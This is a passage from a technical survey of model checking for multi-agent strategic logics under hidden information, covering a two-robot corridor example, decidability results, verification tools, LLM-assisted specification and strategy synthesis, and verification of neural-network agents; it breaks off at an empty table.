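If N2 is an obligation, b can still either go or wait in both states. If a complies and therefore goes at once, can b get through?

If b is memoryless, it must choose the same action in both states. If it always goes, it breaks N2 at start and causes a crash. If it always waits, it obeys N2 but never passes. The obvious strategy, waiting at start and going at a-through, is not uniform.

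With perfect recall, b sees no more than before, but it knows how many steps have passed. It can wait one step for a to clear the corridor and then go. So if ought implies ability, b can have a duty to get through when it remembers the past, but not when it is memoryless.

The strategy depends on a's compliance. If a hesitates for one step, the system is still at start when b goes, so b breaks N2 and may crash. If a might hesitate for up to three steps, b has to wait for four. If a is certain to go eventually but its delay has no limit, no strategy works, because a may go at whichever step b has chosen. If b could see robot a, it would wait for a to pass and then follow.

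Memory can also help agents to combine observations. In an example by Bulling and colleagues, two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a circle with three positions. One robot perceives only the colour of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 2, and the other only its texture, which is the same at positions 0 and 1. If one always pushes and the other always waits, the carriage passes through every position, so even memoryless robots can bring it to any of them, but they cannot keep it there. Robots with perfect recall can let the carriage circle for three steps, work out where it is, take it to the chosen position and hold it there.

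### Having a strategy and knowing which one it is

Suppose the system is at a-through and b is memoryless. Going would take b through, so b has a uniform strategy that succeeds from the actual state. But b has no way of knowing this, since the same strategy would cause a crash at start. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) distinguishes two notions of ability. *Objective* ability requires a strategy that succeeds from the actual state, and *subjective* ability requires one that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. Here is whether b can get through if a complies:

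| | At start, objectively | At start, subjectively | At a-through, objectively | At a-through, subjectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b is memoryless | no | no | yes | no |
| b has perfect recall | yes | yes | yes | yes |

*Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, associates the objective reading with a designer who reasons about the agents' strategies, and the subjective reading with agents who reason about their own. If a designer programs b in advance and knows that the system begins at start, it is enough to check objective ability at start. A robot that has to choose its own strategy needs subjective ability.

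An agent can also know that it has a winning strategy without knowing which one. Suppose b wants some robot to get through at the next step. Waiting achieves this at start, because it lets a pass, and going achieves it at a-through. Since b cannot tell these states apart, it knows that one of its two actions will work but not which one. Logicians say that b has a strategy *de dicto* but not *de re*. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) shows that formulas can express this distinction, as well as the requirement that a strategy be uniform, so a specification can require either kind of ability.

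For a coalition, it also matters whose knowledge counts. Bulling and colleagues require a joint strategy to work from every state that at least one member considers possible, so every member knows it works. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) adds a reading based on common knowledge, in which members must also know that the others know, and so on.

### A ban can tell an agent where it is

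If the designer regiments N2 by removing robot b's option of going at start, b has one action there and two at a-through. Agents normally know which actions are available to them, so b can now tell the two states apart, wait at start and go at a-through. The ban therefore lets a memoryless b get through, which it could not do before.

Whether this is realistic depends on how the designer implements the ban. Agent b gets this information from a barrier it can see or a motor it finds locked, but not from a rule in its instructions. When information is hidden, a norm that agents cannot break can therefore have different effects from one they choose to follow. A checker that deletes b's action when N2 is only an obligation may report an ability that b does not have.

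Galimullin and colleagues model these effects in an epistemic version of ATL with Dynamic Actions, which also has formulas about what agents know. An update now names two groups. For instance,

[¬a-passed : go → {b}, ∅]⁻

removes "go" from the first group wherever a has not passed, and informs the members of both groups whether a has passed. Here the second group is empty, so only b is informed. If the second group contains all agents, the update is public. Galimullin and colleagues compare this to chess, where both players see that a pawn has been promoted. The first group can also be empty. The update

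[¬a-passed : go → ∅, {b}]⁺

grants "go" to nobody but informs b whether a has passed, much like a signal light. A memoryless b can then get through in compliance with N2 and remains free to break it. The designer can therefore supply the information without a barrier.

In the oxygen-tank example, finding the right update takes several attempts. The first robot now detects only the Wi-Fi signal, which is strong in Bob's room, so it cannot tell the salon from the balcony. The second has only a temperature sensor, so it cannot tell the salon from Bob's room. The robots are in the salon, and their goal is to reach Bob in one step, which requires both to move right.

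- Granting "right" to the second robot everywhere is not enough, because neither robot learns where it is.
- Granting it everywhere except in Bob's room tells the second robot that it is in the salon. The first still does not know whether to move right, as it should from the salon, or left, as it should from the balcony.
- Granting it only in the salon, and informing the first robot too, tells both robots where they are, so they can reach Bob.

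Both robots know in advance that the third update would work, so either could ask an administrator for it.

Under this definition, agents learn whether the condition holds even if the update changes none of their actions. Galimullin and colleagues describe a variant in which agents instead use the new actions they receive to infer where they are. This may be closer to how a robot would discover a locked motor, but it cannot express announcements in general.

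### Why working backwards no longer works

The ordinary ATL algorithm gives the wrong answer for a memoryless b. It starts from the states where b has passed, adds a-through, where b can choose to go, and then adds start, where b can choose to wait. It never tests whether the two choices belong to one uniform strategy. Bulling and colleagues explain that a choice in one state also fixes the choice in every state that looks the same, so a program cannot assemble the strategy one state at a time.

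For memoryless agents, a program can instead guess a whole uniform strategy, delete the transitions the strategy does not use, and check that the goal holds on all remaining paths. Model checking ATL is then Δ₂ᴾ-complete, so polynomial time is enough if the program can call a solver for NP problems. The epistemic version of ATL with Dynamic Actions is in the same class.

Even one-step abilities can become harder to check when agents cannot see the whole situation. Bulling and colleagues originally stated that polynomial time was enough, but according to an erratum, this holds only for coalitions of up to two agents, and the problem is NP-hard for larger ones. Members may be unable to tell different states apart, so one member's choice in one state can constrain another's choice in a different state.

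| | Full information | Hidden information, memoryless | Hidden information, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | P-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | undecidable |
| ATL* | 2EXPTIME-complete with perfect recall, PSPACE-complete without memory | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

These results are for models that list every transition. If a model lists its states but describes its transitions by compact rules, hidden information no longer changes the complexity class for memoryless agents, and model checking ATL is Δ₃ᴾ-complete with or without it.

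### Why perfect recall makes the problem undecidable

A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Neither perfect recall nor hidden information makes ATL undecidable by itself. Memoryless strategies are enough when agents have full information, and if information is hidden but agents have no memory, there are only finitely many strategies to try.

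Even both together are manageable for a single agent, because a program can track the set of states the agent considers possible, and a finite model has only finitely many such sets. This method fails for two agents who observe different things, since what one should do may depend on what the other has seen, what the other thinks the first has seen, and so on without end.

Alur and colleagues announced the undecidability result based on unpublished work by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They turn any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape, into a game with three agents in which ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly when the machine never halts. Since no program can decide for every machine whether it halts, no program can decide for every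 such game whether the formula is true.

The game has only finitely many states, so no single state can hold the tape. Instead, the tape is spread over the histories that may have occurred, and agent 3's choices determine which one does. At certain steps, the possible histories, placed side by side, represent the tape, with one history for each cell and others as separators between the cells.

Agents 1 and 2 pass information along this row without communicating. Suppose the machine has to move one cell to the right:

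1. In the history for the current cell, agent 1 must take the action that represents this move, or the game enters an error state.
2. The separator to the right looks the same to agent 1, so agent 1 must take the same action there.
3. That action leads to a state where agent 2 can avoid an error only by taking the matching action.
4. The next cell looks the same to agent 2 as this separator, so agent 2 must take the matching action there too, which places the machine at that cell.

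The two agents do not know which history is occurring, so they can be sure of avoiding an error only if their strategies handle the whole tape correctly. The number of possible histories keeps growing, and the tape grows with it. Dima and Ţiplea note that the construction works for both *de dicto* and *de re* strategies.

### Systems that a program can still check

*Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) reports that model checking is decidable for strategies of bounded size but undecidable for strategies that only have to be finite, so limiting agents to finite memory is not enough without a fixed bound. It also proves that model checking is decidable for a logic in which one resource keeps diminishing, as a robot's battery does. No fixed bound is necessary there, because the formula and the model determine how large a strategy can be.

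With bounded memory, the problem reduces to the memoryless case because the modeller can make an agent's memory part of the state. For b, one bit recording whether the first step has passed is enough.

Another solution is a hierarchy in which each agent observes at least as much as those below it. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that model checking is decidable for such systems, even if the order changes during a run or the hierarchy temporarily lapses. The corridor has such a hierarchy because a sees everything and b sees less. If a also could not tell start from b-through, neither robot would see at least as much as the other, and the basic hierarchy result would no longer apply.

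Model checking is also decidable for agents with perfect recall if all actions are public, as they are in many auctions and card games. If different joint actions occur in two states that look the same to an agent, the agent can tell the resulting states apart. Two histories that look the same therefore contain the same joint actions and can differ only in their initial state. Since there are finitely many initial states, there cannot be an endless row of histories like the one in the undecidability proof. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that model checking ATL* with added knowledge operators is 2EXPTIME-complete for these systems, the same as for ATL* with full information. The result does not cover the corridor, where actions are not all public because b cannot see whether a went or waited.

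Members of a coalition can also share what they learn. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2018) studies systems in which anything an outsider tells one member reaches all of them, although they may start with different information. The paper applies this to a type of fraud in which an attacker passes an identity check with an accomplice's help but cannot pass a later check alone. Stating this requires putting one claim about ability inside another, and the paper's method can check such statements.

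### What an agent ought to do, given what it knows

Hidden information affects obligations as well as abilities. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, begin with three puzzles by Horty. In each, somebody places a coin on a table and hides it from an agent, who may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet wins 10 euros and a wrong one wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in what the agent gets for refraining.

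An *objective* ought depends on the facts, including those the agent does not know. This is Horty's dominance ought, under which the agent ought to ensure whatever all its undominated actions guarantee. If refraining wins 5 euros, the only undominated action is betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on tails when it shows tails. The agent therefore knows that it ought to bet, although betting may win it nothing.

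For a *subjective* ought, one action dominates another only if it is at least as good in every situation the agent considers possible, and better in some. The agent ought to bring about whatever every undominated action guarantees in all those situations.

| Refraining wins | What the agent knows it objectively ought to do | What it subjectively ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 euros | bet, and bet correctly | neither bet nor refrain in particular |
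| 10 euros | neither bet nor refrain in particular | refrain |
| nothing | bet, and bet correctly | bet, but not necessarily correctly |

Each kind of ought has its own version of "ought implies can." The agent has the ordinary ability to fulfil the objective duty to bet correctly, because one of the two bets is correct. But it cannot *knowingly* bet correctly, so the duty gives it no guidance. In the logic of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, an agent can knowingly do whatever it subjectively ought to do, and it also knows that it has the duty. To guarantee this, they require that agents be able to knowingly do the same things in all situations they cannot tell apart.

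Subjective dominance often gives no answer. In the miners' puzzle, it does not require the agent to leave both shafts open, since blocking the shaft the miners are in would save one more miner. Cignarale's logic requires leaving both open because it compares averages.

The corridor shows the same difference. Suppose only the next step matters to b, and a complies with N2. A crash is worth 0, a robot getting through is worth 10, and a step in which nothing changes is worth 4.

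| | At start | At a-through |
|---|---|---|
| b goes | 0 | 10 |
| b waits | 10 | 4 |

Objectively, b ought to wait at start and go at a-through. If b cannot tell which state it is in, neither action dominates, so b has no subjective duty to do either. If b compares the actions by their average value, it ought to wait, since waiting averages 7 and going averages 5. But a memoryless b would reach the same conclusion at every step and never get through. If b remembers that it has already waited once, it knows the corridor is clear, and both kinds of ought require it to go.

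Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hold that an agent should be excused for failing in a duty if it lacked the necessary knowledge, like a doctor who does not know how to stop a patient's bleeding. This would excuse a memoryless b for never getting through, but not for going at start, because b can knowingly avoid that by always waiting. Without memory, b cannot knowingly obey the ban on going at start and also get through, so it needs either a clock or a signal. A designer should therefore test b's duties together as well as one by one.

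## How large a system the tools can check

The corridor has only five states, so a reader can check every claim about it by hand. Real systems have far more. If each of n agents can be in m local states, the whole system can be in up to mⁿ global states. Ten robots with ten possible positions each have up to ten billion combined positions, and an eleventh robot multiplies this number by ten. Researchers call this growth the state explosion. The number of joint actions grows in the same way. If ten robots have three actions each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions in every state.

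The figure mⁿ is an upper limit, since some combinations never occur. Each of the two robots in the corridor can be at its own end, through or crashed, which makes nine combinations, but only five are possible. The number of states still usually grows exponentially. *STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022) models voters under pressure from a coercer, and each extra voter multiplies the number of states by 23. The model has 529 states and 2,216 transitions with two voters, and about 280,000 states and 6.7 million transitions with four.

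### Polynomial time on an exponential graph

The ATL algorithm takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. But Jamroga and Dix point out in *Model Checking Abilities of Agents* that the model's size usually grows exponentially with the number of agents. The model of the ten robots could have about 590 trillion transitions. At a billion transitions a second, a program would need about a week to go through them once, and with an eleventh robot it would need more than six months.

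In practice, engineers describe each agent with a short program, and the tool derives the graph from these programs. *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) therefore measures complexity against the length of the description, using a simplified version of MOCHA's input language. Each agent in this language controls some true-or-false variables and has rules such as "if a has passed, b may set b-passed to true". With thirty such variables, the graph can have more than a billion states.

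By this measure, checking ATL is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists, even if P equals NP. For formulas that concern only the next step, the problem is PSPACE-complete. In both cases, checking whether a given system satisfies a formula is as hard as checking whether any system could satisfy it. van der Hoek and colleagues call the earlier result that ATL is tractable "perhaps misleading".

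Hidden information makes checking harder when the model lists every transition. It probably makes checking easier when the model is described compactly, at least for memoryless agents, because the problem is then PSPACE-complete. An agent that sees less has fewer strategies to check. For example, a robot that sees only its own ten local states and has two actions in each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 uniform strategies. If it saw the whole system, each strategy would have to specify an action for each of ten billion states.

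These are worst-case results, and many real systems are regular enough for a program to do much better.

### What each tool can check

Imperial College London distributes MCMAS, an open-source model checker that takes a separate program for each agent. It supports ATL, as well as formulas about what agents know and whether they behave correctly. Two tools derived from MCMAS check Strategy Logic. STV, the tool that Kurpiewski and colleagues extended, specialises in agents with hidden information. *VITAMIN* (2024) presents a modular tool that lets users combine different kinds of model with different logics. ATL\*AS, by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, is the first tool dedicated to full ATL\*.

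| Tool | What it can check |
|---|---|
| MCMAS | ATL, CTL and formulas about knowledge |
| MCMAS-SLK | Strategy Logic |
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | one-goal Strategy Logic, which includes ATL\* |
| STV | what memoryless agents with hidden information can ensure |
| VITAMIN | several logics, including ATL and a logic of short strategies |
| ATL\*AS | ATL\* with full information, on infinite runs or on runs that end |

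All of these tools need a formula, and writing one takes training. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate English requirements into ATL and ATL\*, and connects the result to VITAMIN. Experts wrote 1,100 examples by hand, many deliberately ambiguous. In the corridor, for instance, "The robots can get through" could mean that each robot can ensure its own passage, which is false at start, or that the two can ensure it together, which is true.

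A small model trained on these examples produced formulas with the intended meaning 84 per cent of the time, and the best commercial model, given a few examples, did so 86 per cent of the time. Another language model, chosen because it agreed most closely with human experts, scored the formulas. A model checker cannot catch the wrong ones, because it will check any well-formed formula, whether or not it has the intended meaning.

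### Storing sets of states compactly

An *explicit* model checker stores every state separately, while a *symbolic* one stores sets of states as formulas or diagrams and computes with those. Symbolic checkers usually use binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts occur only once. If each of twenty robots is either waiting or moving, an even number are waiting in 524,288 of the possible combinations. A diagram with about forty nodes can represent this whole set, because it only has to record whether the number of waiting robots counted so far is odd or even. The operation Pre can work on such diagrams directly, without listing the states.

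Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli implemented both the explicit and symbolic methods for runs that end after a fixed number of steps. They tested them on the claim that a coalition could bring a counter to its maximum. On a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory, the explicit method took over 27 hours to check a model with nearly 500,000 states. The symbolic method took less than an hour and a half to check one with more than three million states.

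A symbolic tool is less predictable, because the size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of its questions, and some sets have no small diagram in any order. The developers of MCMAS tested it on a puzzle in which a general has to win a series of horse races by choosing which horse to run in each. With forty horses, MCMAS took under four minutes with one ordering, almost an hour with another, and more than 24 hours with a third. With the fastest of these orderings, forty horses took less time than thirty-five, because the larger model happened to be more regular.

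Symbolic encoding also does little to help with long formulas. In a second test, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli kept the counter model at about 1,000 states and lengthened the list of values the counter had to reach. ATL\*AS first has to translate such a condition into an automaton, so it runs three translation programs at once and uses whichever finishes first. The total time grew steadily up to eleven values and exponentially from twelve. At nineteen, all three translators ran out of resources.

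Runs that never end are even harder to check. ATL\*AS translates the problem into a parity game, which in these tests was often several orders of magnitude slower than the method for finite runs, though it still compares well with the older alternative. The benchmark is a scheduler that shares one resource among several processes, and the property to check is that each process can ensure it never waits forever.

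| Processes | Time with MCMAS-SL[1G] | Time with ATL\*AS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 3 | 4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 4 | about 4 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| 5 | about 72 minutes | 6.9 seconds |
| 6 | almost 17 hours (60,851 seconds) | 21.4 seconds |

Even with six processes, the model has only 257 states, so the benchmark is little evidence of how the tool would perform on large systems. The gain comes from smaller automata, a newer method for solving parity games and a simpler logic.

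### A security budget, and what it leaves open

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attack on five servers. One attacker scans the servers, exploits weaknesses and tries to gain administrator rights. Two defenders can inspect a server, remove an intruder's processes or restore the server completely, and their actions draw on a shared budget. The symbolic method checked models of this kind with over a million states in less than an hour.

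The defenders needed a budget of at least 10, 12 or 14 units to protect the system in a ten-step attack, depending on how they turned evidence into suspicion.

The formula they checked is ⟨⟨D₁,D₂⟩⟩FG ¬compromised_1, which covers only server 1. On a run that ends, FG φ means that φ holds in the last state. So even with this result, the attacker could control server 1 for a while and copy its data, or another server could still be compromised at the end.

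Real defenders also cannot see everything the attacker does, but checking ATL\* with hidden information and perfect recall is undecidable. The model instead approximates this limit by giving each defender a suspicion level from 0 to 2 for each server. The level changes when the defender inspects the server and determines which actions the defender may take there, so a defender cannot restore a server without any evidence of an attack.

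However, it does not make the defenders' strategies uniform. If two servers look equally suspicious and the attacker is on only one of them, the strategy may still restore the right one every time, while a real defender would have to guess. So the model checker has not proved that defenders with limited information can manage on these budgets. The budgets are better read as minimums, because defenders who follow the same rules and see less cannot succeed with a smaller budget than defenders who see everything would need.

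### Deadlines add states

Norms can also enlarge a model. *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2015) provides an early measurement, using a model of a sea patrol made up of drones, helicopters and boats. At least one member must watch a restricted area at all times. If an unauthorised boat enters, a member must intercept it within three steps, and if nobody does, a member must report this to headquarters within three steps. The patrol has all these duties as a group.

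With three patrol members, two intruders and three-step deadlines, the model had 870,165 states and the check took 25 hours. With one-step deadlines, it had 75,245 states and the check took 16 minutes. Longer deadlines add states because every active duty needs a timer, and the timer's value is part of the state. If b had to pass within three steps of a, the corridor model would likewise need a separate version of a-through for each number of steps remaining.

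These running times are now outdated. They come from running Maude, a general-purpose specification tool, on formulas about what happens on every path, which are easier to check than formulas about what a coalition can ensure. The extra states would also be a problem for a modern tool, though a symbolic one might store them compactly.

The checks also exposed a badly written norm. Gasparini and colleagues wanted exactly one member to intercept each boat and wrote this as a duty with a deadline. The model checker found a run in which a drone started to intercept and a helicopter joined in later. The duty counted as fulfilled as soon as the drone started, so the helicopter did not violate it by joining. Preventing this requires a separate ban on a second interceptor.

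### Merging states and accepting "unknown"

A modeller can shrink a graph by merging states that differ only in details. Suppose we merge start and a-through into one state, "b has not passed and nobody has crashed". In both original states, robot b can avoid a crash at the next step by waiting, so the claim that b can do this is true in the merged state. Robot a cannot ensure in either original state that b passes at the next step, so the claim that a can ensure this is false in the merged state. But b can ensure its own passage at a-through and not at start, so the claim that b can ensure its own passage is undetermined in the merged state.

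The checker handles such gaps with a third truth value, "unknown". To prove that a coalition can ensure something, it counts only the options that work in all the merged states. To refute the claim, it counts every option that might work in at least one of them. If neither attempt succeeds, the answer is "unknown", and the modeller has to split some merged states and try again. Abstraction may therefore fail to settle a question, but any definite answer it gives is reliable.

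Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, generalise this to any number of truth values, such as one for "inconsistent", which is useful when two sensors disagree. They show that the computation required grows only linearly with the number of values, and that a program can translate the problem into ordinary model checking, so existing tools can solve it.

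Hidden information allows a similar shortcut without merging anything. STV can enclose the true answer between two approximations that are easier to compute:

- The upper approximation pretends that the agents see everything. If they cannot reach the goal even then, they cannot reach it with less information.
- The lower approximation works backwards from the goal but treats states that look the same to an agent as a block. It adds a block only if one action leads from all of its states into the set. If the initial state ends up in the set, the agent has a uniform strategy.

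In the earlier example, b is memoryless and cannot tell start from a-through, while a follows N2. The upper approximation includes start, because a robot that saw everything would wait and then go. The lower approximation excludes it, because going from start leads to a crash and waiting leads back into the block. Since the approximations disagree, the method cannot determine whether b has a uniform strategy that works from start, although b has none.

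### Checking one agent at a time

In assume-guarantee reasoning, a program checks each agent against a simplified stand-in for all the other agents, called the assumption. The assumption must allow at least everything the other agents could do to that agent, so an agent that reaches its goal against the assumption also reaches it in the real system. Kurpiewski and colleagues added this method to STV, with a procedure that generates the assumptions automatically.

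The test used the voting model. Each voter casts a vote and decides whether to reveal it, then the coercer decides whether to punish the voter. The claim tested was that voter 1 can ensure the coercer never punishes them unless they voted for candidate 1. The times are for the approximation method, which gave a definite answer in every case that fitted into memory.

| Voters | States, whole system | Time (seconds) | States, with assumption | Time (seconds) |
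|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | under 0.1 | 161 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 12,167 | 0.8 | 1,127 | under 0.1 |
| 4 | about 280,000 | out of memory | 7,889 | 0.8 |
| 5 | out of memory | – | about 55,200 | 11 |

The number of states still grows exponentially, but each extra voter now multiplies it by 7 instead of 23, which made room for at least one more voter. The claim also seems easy, since a voter can apparently make it true by voting for candidate 1.

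An agent that fails against the assumption may still succeed in the real system, because the assumption may include behaviour that the other agents would never show. Dividing the goal among the members is a further problem for a coalition, which the test avoided by using a coalition of one. In the corridor, "both robots get through" divides into one goal per robot only with a norm like N2, because neither robot can ensure its own part without relying on the other.

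*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) proposes two assume-guarantee schemes for ATL\* with hidden information, both for asynchronous systems, in which agents do not all act at the same moment. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) reports noticeable improvements for large models whose agents have independent goals, where one would expect the method to work best.

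### Repeated parts and identical agents

Large systems often contain the same component many times. *Hierarchical Models of Multi-Agent Systems* (Galimullin, Jamroga and colleagues, 2026) lets a modeller describe a component once and insert it wherever it occurs. In the paper's example, a voting procedure uses the same registration module for online and on-site registration. Writing out every copy can make a model impractically large. If each of thirty modules contains one copy of every module after it, the full model has over 500 million module copies.

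Their algorithm works on the modules directly. For each module, it determines whether the coalition can reach its goal inside, can at least exit safely and perhaps reach the goal later, or can do neither. Model checking is PSPACE-complete in general, but it takes time linear in the size of the hierarchical description if formulas are short and every module has only a few exits. A registration module, for example, might have only the exits "accepted" and "rejected". But the method helps only with parts of a system that run one after another. Agents that do not appear in the current module stand idle, so modules do not prevent the explosion in the number of states when many robots act at once.

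In a parameterised model, the modeller writes one template for identical agents, and the checker tries to prove a claim for any number of copies. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* lists three experimental tools for this: MCMAS-P for systems with an unlimited number of agents, MCMAS-S for their security properties, and MCMAS-OP for open systems, which agents can join or leave. Agents of the same type have to be interchangeable. A warehouse of identical robots would qualify, but N1 treats a and b differently, so the designer would need a separate template for each role. The same idea extends to agents controlled by neural networks.

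### Short strategies, and language models that propose them

A model checker can also restrict the search to strategies that are simple to describe. A *natural strategy* is an ordered list of rules, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. Robot b could use this one:

1. If a has passed and b has not, go.
2. Otherwise, wait.

The logic NatATL adds a limit k to the usual ATL formula. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k ψ means that coalition A can ensure ψ with a natural strategy whose conditions have a total length of at most k. A positive answer is useful in practice because a person or a small controller can follow the strategy. A negative answer is weaker than in ATL because a longer strategy might still work.

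For a fixed k, checking takes polynomial time in the size of the model, but the number of candidate strategies grows very quickly with k. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on this number with k² in the exponent. With ten symbols for writing conditions and two actions, the bound rises from 40,000 candidates for k = 2 to more than 10²⁶ for k = 5. Checking a good candidate that has already been found takes comparatively little computation.

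They therefore use a language model, Qwen3-32B, to propose strategies. Its prompt contains the model of the system, the coalition, the goal and the limit. VITAMIN then checks whether the proposed strategy uses only available actions, stays within the limit and ensures the goal. If the strategy fails, the language model receives an explanation and can try again. Bad proposals waste time, but they cannot produce a false guarantee because the method accepts a strategy only after VITAMIN has certified it.

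The outcome was correct in 92 per cent of 1,411 test cases. In 41 cases, the language model proposed a strategy that failed. In another 72, it proposed no valid strategy, although an ordinary ATL check indicated that one existed. Some of these 72 may not be mistakes, because the ATL check ignores the length limit and there may have been no strategy short enough. The figures leave out 51 cases where the model's output was cut off.

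NatSTV, an older tool that searches exhaustively, took 0.8 seconds for a model with 6 states and about five minutes for one with 12 states. It timed out at 14 states. The new method took about 70 seconds for 6 states, and about 200 seconds for 50 states with a coalition of 11 agents and a limit of k = 100.

An exhaustive search that finishes without finding a strategy proves that no natural strategy within the limit exists, but a language model's failure to find one does not prove this by itself. The new method can establish a negative answer only when the ATL check finds that the coalition has no strategy of any length. The method also reduces only the explosion of strategies, not the explosion of states, because the prompt has to contain the whole model of the system, written out state by state.

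## Checking agents controlled by neural networks

VITAMIN can certify a natural strategy because the strategy is a short list of rules. A neural network can also serve as a strategy, since it assigns an action to every observation, but it is not written as rules. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, usually in a simulation, and receives numerical rewards. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the agent earns more reward. The resulting strategy is called a policy, and it is fixed once training stops because the weights no longer change.

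This changes the question from whether some strategy of b ensures ψ, as ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ψ requires, to whether b's trained policy does.

### Able but not disposed

Fixing b's policy has the same effect on the model as a very strict social law. The checker deletes every action that the policy does not choose, which leaves b one action in each state. (If the policy has a memory, the memory has to be part of the state.) Suppose b's training has taught it to go at start. Then:

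- In the original corridor, ⟨⟨b⟩⟩G ¬crash is true at start, because b could wait.
- In the corridor with b's policy fixed, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬crash is false at start, because b goes and a may go too.

So b is able to avoid a crash but is not disposed to. Strategy Logic can express this in a single formula, with a free variable p that stands for the trained policy:

⟨⟨x⟩⟩y(b, x)(a, y)G ¬crash ∧ ¬y(b, p)(a, y)G ¬crash.

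If b's trained policy ensures something, b is able to ensure it. The strategy is uniform, because a network's output depends only on its inputs and its memory. But if the policy fails, b may still be able to ensure the same thing with a different one.

Questions about norms differ in which policies they hold fixed:

| Question | Robot b | Robot a |
|---|---|---|
| Does N1 prevent crashes once b follows it? | any policy that obeys N1 | any policy |
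| Can b get through, as its duty requires? | any policy | any policy, or any that obeys N2 |
| Will b obey N1? | its trained policy | any policy |
| Will these two robots crash? | its trained policy | its trained policy |

Assigning blame to b requires both kinds of check, because blame depends on what b did and on what else it could have done. Equilibrium analysis assumes that agents respond to incentives, but a trained policy responds to a new fine only if the fine is among its inputs. The designer has to retrain b with the fine in the reward and then check what b has learned.

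In the five-state corridor, checking whether b's policy obeys N1 takes one lookup. But a real robot's sensors produce real numbers, and infinitely many readings can correspond to start, so a checker has to reason about the network's output for a whole region of inputs at once.

### A neural network as a list of inequalities

The first tool for checking the strategic abilities of agents with neural components came in 2020 from Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*. Their agents use networks only for perception, while ordinary control logic determines which actions are available. Each step has three parts:

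1. Every agent chooses one of the actions its control logic permits.
2. The joint action determines the new state of the environment and of each agent's private data.
3. Each agent's network turns the new state into a percept, such as a warning, which affects what the agent may do next.

Training fixes an agent's perception but leaves its choice of action open, so one can ask what the agent can achieve with that perception.

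The logic is a bounded fragment of ATL\*. Its basic formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xᵏφ means that coalition A can bring about φ after exactly k steps. The bound is necessary because the states contain real numbers. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proves that even for a single neural agent, it is undecidable whether the system ever reaches a given condition. With the bound, verification is PSPACE-hard and takes at most exponential time on a nondeterministic machine.

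The tool translates the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then either finds values that satisfy all the inequalities or proves that none exist.

The networks consist mostly of units called ReLUs. Such a unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs x = max(0, z). This function is not linear, but it has two linear pieces, and a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 can select between them. Suppose a unit in b's network computes z = 2d − 4, where d is the distance to the other robot, between 0 and 5 metres. Then z lies between −4 and 6, and the unit becomes four inequalities:

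- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ 2d − 4
- x ≤ 6δ
- x ≤ 2d − 4 + 4(1 − δ)

At d = 3, the unit should output 2. With δ = 1, the inequalities force x to be exactly 2. With δ = 0, they require x to be at least 2 and at most 0, which is impossible. At d = 1, only δ = 0 works, and x is 0. The inequalities therefore describe the unit exactly, and a longer list of such inequalities describes a whole network.

To check a claim about ability, the tool looks for a counterexample. Suppose the claim is that one aircraft can be safe after one step whatever a second aircraft does. A counterexample gives, for each action of the first aircraft, a reply by the second that makes the next state unsafe. The program therefore contains one copy of the next state for each action of the first aircraft and represents the second aircraft's replies with 0–1 variables. If each side has two actions, the number of copies doubles with every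 step. Checking a claim about five steps requires 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 later states, each with its own inequalities for the networks.

### Two aircraft, five seconds ahead

Akintunde and colleagues tested the tool on a prototype collision-avoidance system called VerticalCAS, which gives a pilot one of nine advisories every second. The system has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network has seven hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, so it needs up to 315 variables like δ. Both aircraft in the test used the system, whereas earlier work had assumed that the other aircraft flew level. Each pilot could choose between two accelerations at a time.

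The aircraft started less than 100 feet apart vertically, with 25 seconds left until they lost horizontal separation. The tool checked whether one pilot could ensure a vertical distance of more than 100 feet after k seconds. These are its running times in seconds when it put the whole question into one program, for four initial altitudes of the other aircraft relative to this pilot's. A dash means the run took more than an hour.

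| k | −30 feet | 10 feet | 50 feet | 90 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
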